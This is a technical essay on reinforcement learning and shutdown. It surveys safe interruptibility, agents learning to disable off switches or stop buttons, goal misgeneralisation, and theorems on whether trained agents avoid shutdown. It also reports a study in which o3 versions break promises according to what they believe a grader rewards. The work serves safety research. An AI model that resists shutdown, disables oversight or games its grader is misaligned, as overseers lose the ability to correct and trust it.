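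The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm that trains its critic to give the policy the least favourable values that still fit the data. This is somewhat like the worst-case rule for missing probability. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Halfcheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "replay" data from many different policies.

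| Dataset | Policy in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

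On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. Hopper earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, so an agent maximising the negated reward should fall over at once. But ATAC agents trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. Imitation alone doesn't explain this, because a network trained to copy the recorded actions scored only 53.3.

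Li and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's pessimism and to how the data was recorded. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the good ones. Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the data when they changed the rewards. A policy that falls therefore reaches states outside the data, and a pessimistic agent gives those states a low value. The agent's best option is to stay among the recorded states for as long as possible, which for Hopper means not falling. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

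In halfcheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly, so an agent can stay within the data without running well. Training with the wrong rewards at best roughly matched copying in most cases. The wrong rewards did much worse on the medium-expert data, because the recordings contained both good and bad ways to keep going and only the true reward distinguished between them. The expert data contained hardly any bad behaviour to imitate, so the reward made little difference. Hopper's replay data are an intermediate case, where there are many ways to stay within the data and the true reward clearly helps.

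A set of robot arm tasks tested the explanation in a different way. Success meant finishing quickly, but under the negated reward the arm earned more by never finishing. Recordings of success ended in a terminal state, which counts as staying in the data forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps without reaching one. This terminal label had more influence than the reward did. In opening a door, for example, ATAC succeeded 95% of the time with the negated reward, compared with 81% for copying the recordings.

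The proof behind the survival instinct concerns the data support, the set of states and actions that occur in the training data with positive probability. Li and colleagues consider every reward function that matches the recorded rewards inside the support and takes any values outside it, down to some very low minimum. They call an algorithm sufficiently pessimistic if, given enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, whichever of these reward functions is the true one.

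One of those reward functions subtracts a large penalty, say 1,000, for each step outside the support. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learned policy's return under this function is at most 1 below that of a policy that never leaves the support. The learned policy can gain at most 10 in ordinary reward by leaving, because 10 is the largest possible return. Its total discounted penalty can therefore be at most 11, which limits its discounted number of steps outside the support to 0.011. This argument depends little on the rewards in the data, so it also works when those rewards are wrong.

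The proof requires that some policy can stay within the support, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding that policy. It also covers only certain algorithms, including ATAC but not CQL. Li and colleagues tested CQL anyway. With wrong rewards, it almost always failed to keep a simulated two-legged walker on its feet, except when the data came from an expert. Its score on the medium data fell from 81.4 to between 1.2 and 14.5. Penalising untried actions in familiar states is apparently not always enough to keep an agent among those states.

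Even ATAC's guarantee is weaker in practice than the theorem may suggest. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed all recorded steps that broke a safety rule and trained on the rest. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's safety limit on nine of 16 tasks, but on one it exceeded the limit almost sixfold. In the main experiments, the agents trained without the true reward, but the researchers used it to choose each algorithm's degree of pessimism from a few settings.

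The term "survival instinct" could mislead readers thinking about shutdown, because it refers to the agent's tendency to stay within its data, not to stay switched on. Li and colleagues removed the falls from Hopper's data because a recorded fall with a terminal label would be part of the support, so the agent could fall and still stay within its data. Similarly, if a sorting robot's records include a shutdown every evening, pessimism would give it no reason to resist that shutdown. But it might well avoid an unprecedented shutdown at noon, along with any other unprecedented event, even a beneficial one.

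### Which agents act on the estimate

A wrong estimate changes what an agent does only if something uses it. An agent trained by Q-learning normally takes the action with the highest Q, so an inflated estimate for the lever at the bench makes it pull the lever. Even in a completely unfamiliar state, the agent compares only the actions available there, so if its network adds 100 to the estimate for every action in front of the shutdown screen, its choice does not change.

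The overall level of the estimate matters for an agent that looks ahead. If a planner like MuZero could predict the shutdown screen, its value network's average-looking estimate of 9 would factor into its decision whether to go there. But a planner that has never seen the screen would have difficulty predicting it, so its world model may make an error before its value network affects the decision.

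Some recent systems have a separate policy but still use the critic when choosing actions. The simplest way is to sample several actions from the policy and take the one the critic rates highest. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with methods that adjust an action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. One of those methods reached higher estimates than all the others, but its actions were the least like those in the data and performed poorly. Choosing only among actions sampled from the policy limits how much the critic's errors can affect what the agent does.

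The critic's mistakes about unseen actions can still affect behaviour after training, even when the actor then chooses without the critic, as in CoinRun, because an algorithm like DDPG has already trained the actor to prefer actions that the critic overrated. The critic's estimates for states that never appeared in training have no such effect. DDPG updates the actor only at recorded states and computes the critic's targets from only recorded next states, so training never uses the critic's value for the shutdown screen. If an engineer later shows the screen to a saved copy of the critic and it outputs 9, that estimate played no part in shaping the actor's behaviour. What the actor does when shown the screen depends on how its own network generalises.

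## Interruptions that learning algorithms ignore or take into account

When a supervisor overrides the sorting robot at its familiar bench, the effect on the robot's later behaviour depends mostly on the learning algorithm and on how the code records the overridden step.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. The robot therefore averages 0.5 for fetching boxes, which gives it a reason to stay inside and sort, although its designers wanted it to go out. Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that learn the original task despite the interruptions and neither avoid nor seek them.

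### Three objectives that give different answers

In the modified-action MDP of Langlois and Everitt, P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Reinforcement learning algorithms optimize several different objectives, which all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary MDP but can lead to different policies when the agent's actions are overridden.

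Suppose the sorting robot has to choose one of two benches and stay there. The reward for sorting is 1 per step at the main bench and 0.8 at the side bench, the reward for idling is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the main bench, an override turns half of the robot's sorting steps into idling. Nobody overrides it at the side bench.

The most direct objective is to maximise the reward that the agent actually collects:

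π = argmax E[Σ γᵗRₜ | π]

The main bench yields 0.5 per step on average, for a return of 5, and the side bench yields 8, so the robot chooses the side bench. Evolution strategies optimize this objective.

Q-learning instead looks for a solution to the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for the executed action, E averages over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. P_A doesn't appear in the equation. At the main bench, Q for sorting is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the robot chooses that bench. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is optimal in the MDP without overrides, because the equation is identical to the optimality equation for that MDP.

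The remaining objective uses the value of the agent's own policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Now a′ is the next action rather than the best one, and the agent chooses the action with the highest Q. With overrides, "the next action" could mean the action the policy selects or the one the machine executes. Langlois and Everitt call the resulting values the virtual and the empirical policy value. In the virtual version, the next action at the main bench is always "sort", which gives 10 again. In the empirical version, half of the next actions are "idle", and the average value of the bench is 5.

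| Objective | Main bench | Side bench | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise observed reward | 5 | 8 | Side |
| Bellman optimality | 10 | 8 | Main |
| Virtual policy value | 10 | 8 | Main |
| Empirical policy value | 5 | 8 | Side |

Maximising reward and maximising the empirical policy value agree in this example, but the empirical version only accounts for overrides at later steps and ranks the current action as if the machine were sure to execute it. Langlois and Everitt show the difference in a one-step task with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1, where the machine tends to execute whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of the policy-value method always selected the action with reward 1, so the machine usually executed a different one, and their average reward was −0.46. An evolution strategy selected the action with reward −1 about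 65% of the time and averaged 0.55.

This matters for supervision because an agent can evade overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can adapt its policy to avoid triggering them. An agent that maximises observed reward has an incentive to do both. One that maximises the empirical policy value has an incentive to do only the first, and the other two objectives give an incentive to do neither.

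The empirical objective can also have no solution. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, a second gives a reward of −2 and ends it, and a third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces the third action with the second only if the policy always selects the third. Under any other policy, the third action is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always select it. Once it does, the override applies, the action's value drops to −0.8, and the agent should stop selecting it.

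### Why Q-learning arrives at the uninterrupted values

Q-learning can learn the values of a world without interruptions from interrupted experience, because overrides change how often each Q-table entry is updated but not the value it moves towards. Suppose the robot's policy selects "sort" at the main bench, but the override makes the arm idle. The code records the executed action, so Q-learning updates the entry for idling towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the correct value of idling once and then sorting freely. The entry for sorting doesn't change until the robot sorts, and then its target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Even if another override comes at the next step, the target contains the value of the best next action, as though the robot were free to take it.

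Langlois and Everitt prove that the whole table converges. The discount factor scales down any error that an entry for the next state adds to the target, so the largest error tends to shrink. The proof requires that learning rates fall at a suitable pace and that the robot execute every action in every state infinitely often. If the supervisor never lets the robot sort, the entry for sorting keeps its starting value. Random exploration doesn't solve this, because the supervisor can override exploratory actions too.

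The result also depends on recording the executed action. If the code recorded "sort" each time the policy selected it, half of those records would show a reward of 0. The entry for sorting would satisfy Q = 0.5 + 0.9Q and settle at 5, and the robot would go to the side bench. The algorithm would still be Q-learning, but its estimates would include the override as part of how the workshop behaves.

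*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) found that a Q-learning agent learned to disable a stop button. The agent earned 10 points per step in one cell of a grid and lost 1 per step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes pressed the button, which moved the agent away from the rewarding cell by remote control. When interrupted during training, the agent learned to walk to the button and disable it first, which earned it 9,945 of a possible 9,967 points per trial. The agent probably learned this because the code attributed the remote-control moves to its own actions, so Q-learning counted the lost reward. When Riedl and Harrison instead gave the agent simulated observations and rewards while the button was down, its records showed no interruption, and it left the button alone.

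Code can also record an interruption as a termination, which has a stronger effect. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), ending the episode at each emergency stop made a policy avoid stops even without a penalty, and its success rate at the task collapsed.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces two small tasks in which ignoring such interference has opposite consequences. In Off-Switch, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50, and loses 1 at every step. One cell in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first taking a longer path to step on a button. An interrupted episode totals −100 and an uninterrupted one less than 50, so an agent that doesn't press the button averages below −25. Pressing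 it earns more reward, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

In Whisky-Gold, the agent walks to a gold coin worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, 90% of its later actions are random, and it takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the designers want the agent to go around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on versions of both tasks. They made the whisky grid smaller. Random steps do less harm on a small grid, so they biased the drunken steps away from the gold. Two of the algorithms are forms of Sarsa, which updates Q with the value of one next action instead of the maximum over all next actions. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one the machine executed.

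| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm's final policies were the same in every run, although Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies during training on Off-Switch, probably because its learning rate was fixed.

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both tasks. Q-learning values the corridor as if nothing could hold the agent there, so it treats the button as only a detour. It values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold after drinking it, so it treats the whisky as 5 extra points with no drawback. In both tasks, something replaces the agent's chosen action, but that alone does not distinguish a supervisor the agent should yield to from damage it should avoid.

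A designer can make Q-learning ignore an override but learn to avoid the whisky by logging the executed action during the override and the chosen action after the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the replacement action depends only on the current state and the policy's choice there. The designer must also know in advance which kind of interference to expect. If nobody anticipated a worn motor, whether the robot learns to look after its motors will depend on which action the code happens to log.

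### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not predict the result

Leike and colleagues had a simpler explanation, which is that an on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm can learn the value of a different one. In their experiments, the on-policy algorithm A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow drank the whisky, but stopped when they gave it an on-policy Sarsa update.

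Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy yet behaves like Q-learning in both tasks. An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its update target uses the executed next action. In an ordinary MDP, the chosen and executed actions are the same, so there is no need to specify which one Sarsa uses. Two correct implementations of Sarsa could therefore respond to a supervisor in opposite ways.

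Small changes in implementation can alter how Rainbow responds. Engineers often speed up learning by using targets that add up three real rewards before bootstrapping. Leike and colleagues found that with this setting Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the target now included rewards from two later steps that could be random. They turned the setting off so that it would not affect the comparison. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after they also changed its code to record the executed action.

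### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved the result for Q-learning in 2016, for interruptions that temporarily impose a fixed policy on the agent. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the situations it reaches, its choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that would never be interrupted again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In their counterexample, one route is worth 2 without interruptions and another is worth 1.8. If the first route is interrupted often enough, its value drops below 1.75, and Sarsa settles on the second, where it is never interrupted again. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action from the uninterrupted policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

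The proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes, because an agent that always obeys it from the start may never explore some actions. One schedule that satisfies the theorem makes the agent obey at step t with probability 1 − 1/log t, which is about 93% after a million steps and 96% after a trillion. This schedule allows for an operator who presses the button constantly, and a real agent could probably obey much more reliably and still explore enough.

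Orseau and Armstrong also studied environments more general than MDPs. AIXI doesn't explore enough to be safely interruptible in these environments, but they proved a weaker version of safe interruptibility for a related agent. This agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history, and sometimes acts at random. Its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to 0 despite the interruptions.

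### Deleting the interrupted steps

A designer who deletes interrupted episodes from the training data can cause the agent to be interrupted more often. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example. Before discounting, action b is worth 1/2 and action a is worth 1/3, because a leads either to a state worth 2/3 or to a poorer one. A supervisor interrupts every episode that reaches the poorer state, and the code deletes those episodes. In the remaining episodes, a always leads to the state worth 2/3, so the agent switches to a and the supervisor has to interrupt it more often. Discarding crashed training runs can produce the same bias.

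Deleting data is more tempting when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car can learn to tailgate even though nobody has interrupted it.

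The paper proves that Q-learning doesn't prevent interruptions from affecting what agents learn if each agent records only its own actions. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 when they choose the same digit, and an operator often forces the second to choose 1. The first agent then learns that choosing 0 is rarely rewarded, but it can't attribute this to the operator. The problem disappears if each agent records everyone's executed actions, but the tables become very large.

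El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose signalling to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and deleting those steps. They acknowledge that deletion can distort what agents learn about transitions. If the code removes every step that leads to a particular state, the agents learn that the state is unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion causes no such distortion when the interruption depends only on the situation before the step and not on where the step leads. For example, deleting a step because Adam braked at the start of it causes no distortion, but deleting it because the car ended up in a ditch can.

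### After control returns

An override can also disturb an agent that has finished learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that fly to a destination among ten other aircraft. Each drone's sensors often lose track of the traffic and the destination, so its network keeps a memory of earlier observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating with observations from a flight path the network didn't choose.

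To separate the effect of the memory from the effect of the drone's new position, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight. The copied memory alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Wiping the memory when control returned made collisions more frequent, because the drone also lost useful information. The researchers also flew each route twice, once with overrides and once without. The flight with overrides failed and the other succeeded in about 48% of all pairs when there was one override of 20 steps, compared with about 30% when there were four overrides of five steps each.

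Conrad and colleagues then gave the network two more inputs: the action it had proposed and a flag for whether a supervisor had replaced it. Across three network designs, the share of flights that collided only because of an override fell from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06, and the share that failed only because of an override fell from 0.23 to between 0.07 and 0.14. The simulation was two-dimensional and simplified, and the tests with a human operator involved only one person.

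The training code left overridden steps out of the actor's update, because the actor hadn't chosen those actions, but kept them for the critic and the memory. This is less drastic than deleting the steps, but it doesn't amount to safe interruptibility, because the actor's earlier steps still receive credit or blame for what happened during the override. In training, overrides began at random times, whatever the drone was doing, so the drones had little opportunity to learn to avoid them anyway.

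### From repeated interruptions to a permanent one

All of these agents were interrupted repeatedly in training, or resumed their task afterwards, or both. The theorems require repetition. Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and Langlois and Everitt's assumes that it visits every state infinitely often. A permanent shutdown violates both assumptions. The interruption in Off-Switch lasts until the end of the episode, but the agent goes on learning in the next one.

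Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) defines the problem just as narrowly, as ensuring that an agent doesn't learn from interruptions to avoid future ones. An agent might avoid its first interruption for other reasons. Riedl and Harrison also tested an agent whose stop button was never pressed during training. When the simulated human began pressing it, the agent didn't disable it, and its score fell from 9,967 to 5,655. Its table included the penalty for walking to the button but not the button's effect. An agent that plans with a model of the world could predict the loss, and the experiment doesn't show what such an agent would do.

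Q-learning's treatment of overrides also does not imply a value for the end of all input. Its target uses the best action in the next state, and there is no next state after a permanent power cut. Even if the robot's learning algorithm ignored overrides at its bench, the robot's value estimate for the lever could still come from a termination label or from how its network generalises.

A designer may not want an agent to ignore interruptions it knows about in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is switched off every night at 2 am. It shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, and they think this may need a completely different solution. An agent that acts as if the interruption will never come has no reason to secure its work before 2 am. Training for neutrality about shutdown has a different aim, since a neutral agent could expect the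 shutdown and prepare for it without using resources to change when it happens.

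## Goals that fit the training record and differ outside it

Whether an agent would use resources to avoid a shutdown depends partly on what it learned to aim for, and its behaviour in training only partly shows what that is. Suppose the sorting robot has only ever worked at its bench. A reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each step of sorting makes this behaviour optimal. So does one that also gives 100 for each step in a locked storeroom that the robot can't reach from the bench. Both functions give the same rewards for everything the robot has done, but they make different behaviour optimal if someone carries it to the storeroom.

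### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training record equally well, because the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one.

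The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. In one maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape fit the training record equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

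In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, although they needed only half. An agent might similarly come to pursue its own continued operation, which helped it earn nearly every reward it received, but this experiment didn't test that.

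A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese but could learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, always running to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

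They propose training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mistake loses it more reward during training. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best on this objective is also within 0.01 of optimal for any mixture of the same mazes. Existing methods of this kind don't always find such a policy, but in the experiments they were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on random mazes. The designer must still be able to generate the situations that expose the mistake and reward the agent correctly in them. For a shutdown, that means adding it to the simulator and deciding what reward the agent should get when it happens.

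### Which rewards behaviour can't tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much an observer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data. Even someone who knows every optimal action in every state can't recover the rewards. To build another reward function with the same optimal actions, choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state s, and then choose rewards R so that

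E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Here E averages over the possible next states s′. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method produces all the reward functions with the same optimal policies.

Suppose the robot can only sort or idle at its bench, and the discount factor is 0.9. If Ψ is 10, the reward for sorting must be 10 − 9 = 1. If Ψ is −10, it must be −10 + 9 = −1. In both cases the reward for idling must be lower, so the robot sorts all day. In a task that never ends, we therefore can't even tell from the robot's behaviour whether its rewards are positive or negative, although the sign can determine whether it would choose to be switched off.

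An observer who sees only where an optimal agent goes learns less, because the agent's path puts almost no constraint on the rewards in unvisited states. Skalse and colleagues point out an exception. If the robot could walk through an open door but never does, leaving must be no better than staying under its reward function. A room beyond the door that gives a reward of 5 per step is worth 50, so it fits the robot's behavior only if stepping through the door carries a penalty large enough to offset that value.

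Reward functions can also give an action the same average reward but divide it differently among the possible results. Suppose a sorted part lands in the tray half the time and on the floor otherwise. One reward function assigns 2 to the tray and 0 to the floor, and another assigns 1 to both. The average is 1 either way, so the robot behaves identically. If someone tilts the bench so that every part lands on the floor, the reward for sorting becomes 0 under the first function and stays 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences can give a learned reward function any expected values for actions whose effects change between training and deployment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. Training can therefore leave the value of an action open even when the robot stays at its familiar bench.

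### From unvisited states to a shutdown action

The most direct argument that this ambiguity leads agents to avoid shutdown builds on two earlier results. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) found that in many environments where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and stay running. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended this beyond optimal policies to decision rules that can be redirected by reassigning rewards. But training favours reward functions that fit the task over other possible ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the result still holds under this restriction.

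The training-compatible goals are all reward functions under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. The agent then enters a new state, where one action leads with certainty to a shutdown state. The shutdown state has its own reward, which the agent receives once. The other actions lead to more states that never occurred in training. No reward is negative.

Some of those other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to keep returning it to them. Let N be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If the agent can enter a room immediately and stay there, and the discount factor is 0.9, then N is 10, the same as the return from earning 1 per step at the bench.

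Under some goals, shutting down is the best action. Suppose such a goal gives reward T to the shutdown state and reward r to a recurrent state. Shutting down is worth T and the recurrent state is worth at least N × r, so T ≥ N × r. If N is above 1, T must be larger than r. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth only r and the recurrent state is worth at least N × T, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap doesn't change the reward of any state visited in training, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible.

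If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown produces n different swapped goals that avoid it. No two goals that favour shutdown produce the same swapped goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the reassigned goals avoid shutdown.

With n = 4, a robot might be in a corridor with an off switch and four rooms, any of which it can enter and stay in. The switch gives a reward of 50 once, and the rooms give 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step. The best room is worth 4 × 10 = 40, so the robot switches itself off. If the 50 is swapped with any room's reward, that room is worth 500 and the switch at most 4, so the robot stays on. The robot therefore stays on under four of these five goals, or 80%. There are 120 ways to assign the five rewards to the five places, and the 50 is on the switch in 24 of them, so the share over all assignments is also 80%.

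The fraction is a lower limit. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, at least one room always gives a reward of 4 or more per step and is worth at least 40, while the switch is worth at most 5, so the robot avoids shutdown under all 120 assignments.

To turn a count of compatible goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one of those goals uniformly at random. There are infinitely many of them, so "uniformly" needs a definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests limiting the rewards to a fixed range and rounding them, which makes the set finite. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that theorems of this kind describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any particular agent. It calls Krakovna and Kramar's result analytic, not experimental, and says it is an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

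### Whether the agent has learned a goal

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal and that a reward function can represent it. Alexander Turner, who worked on both of the earlier power-seeking results, has argued that "reward is not the optimization target". On this view, reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters during training, and the network needn't represent the reward, let alone pursue it. If the robot picks up a part and receives a reward, training strengthens whatever computation led to that action, such as a response to the part's shape.

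Krakovna and Kramar can accept much of this, because their learned goal need not be the training reward. Their proof applies less well to an agent that doesn't consistently pursue any one reward function. Some reward function will nearly always fit an agent's behaviour afterwards, but assuming that the agent pursues one is useful only if it predicts behaviour in advance. According to proposals listed in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a powerful AI might learn to pursue reward, to follow a mixture of context-dependent patterns, or to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each can produce behaviour that training favours.

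Turner's claim is also contested. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, cites gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments to settle which ones. The answer may well vary between algorithms. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but nothing in the definition of a policy network updated from a reward signal requires it to.

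Language models now provide some evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they could break an explicit promise to finish.

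A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training apparently made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that trained models don't aim at reward, but the test can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

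Højmark and colleagues also point out that when no grader is present, the approval such a model was tracking is undefined. A permanent shutdown after deployment could be such a case. A model that chooses whatever the grader would reward may have no way to evaluate an event that no grader will score. Its choice would then depend on how it extends the idea of a grader to that event.

### How likely each goal is

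*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. In its example, someone comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. The number of alternatives doesn't make walking away unlikely, because the person has already learned about theft and cruelty. Likewise, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one, and an agent that has learned to honour requests may honour an unfamiliar request to shut down.

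The maze experiments support this objection. Goals drawn uniformly would send the mouse to every part of an unfamiliar maze, and few would favor the upper right corner. But Langosco and colleagues report that mice trained with the cheese always in that corner also went there in new mazes.

Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, some with a colour or shape it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

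This consistency supports Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that agents learn something like a goal, at least in simple mazes with no shutdown option. However, the scores are evidence against a uniform draw of goals. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals, and they kept some of their preference for the first goal's features after training on the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The goals therefore follow a pattern, but the pattern may be hard to guess for a new network without testing it.

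Suppose training favours simple goals, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. In the corridor example, the original goal and the four swapped ones include one that favours shutdown and four that avoid it. If all five are equally long, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 80%. If the goal that favours shutdown is two bits shorter than each of the others, it is four times as likely as each, and the probability of avoiding shutdown falls to 50%. If it is four bits shorter, that probability is 20%, and if it is two bits longer, about 94%. The count of goals is four to one in every case, so estimating the probability also requires some knowledge of which goals are easy for networks to learn.

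One very simple goal assigns a reward of 0 to every unvisited state. All five options in the corridor are then worth 0, and a swap doesn't change the goal. The proof doesn't cover this case, because multiplying a reward of 0 by the number of visits doesn't make it larger. The robot's choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

Other simple goals would favour staying on. An agent that has learned to keep moving right needs to keep running, whatever rewards one could assign to the states ahead. One could stop assuming a uniform draw and argue instead that most goals networks learn take time to pursue. That argument seems more promising to me than counting reward functions, but it needs evidence about learned goals that the theorem doesn't supply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more broadly that results in this literature give only limited support to the claim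 that power is useful for a wide range of goals when they rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment.

### Negative rewards, discounting and reachability

The assumption that rewards are never negative matters a lot, because the robot receives the shutdown state's reward only once. If rewards in the corridor range from −1 to −5, switching off gives −5 at worst, while even the best room gives a total of −10 over time, so the robot switches itself off under every assignment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* instead treats shutdown as a state that loops back to itself, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, so its reward would recur at every step. Neither paper gives the counts below, which come from applying the two conventions to the corridor.

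| Five rewards to assign | Assignments that avoid shutdown if it pays once | Assignments that avoid shutdown if it pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 96 of 120 | 96 of 120 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 120 of 120 | 96 of 120 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | 0 of 120 | 96 of 120 |

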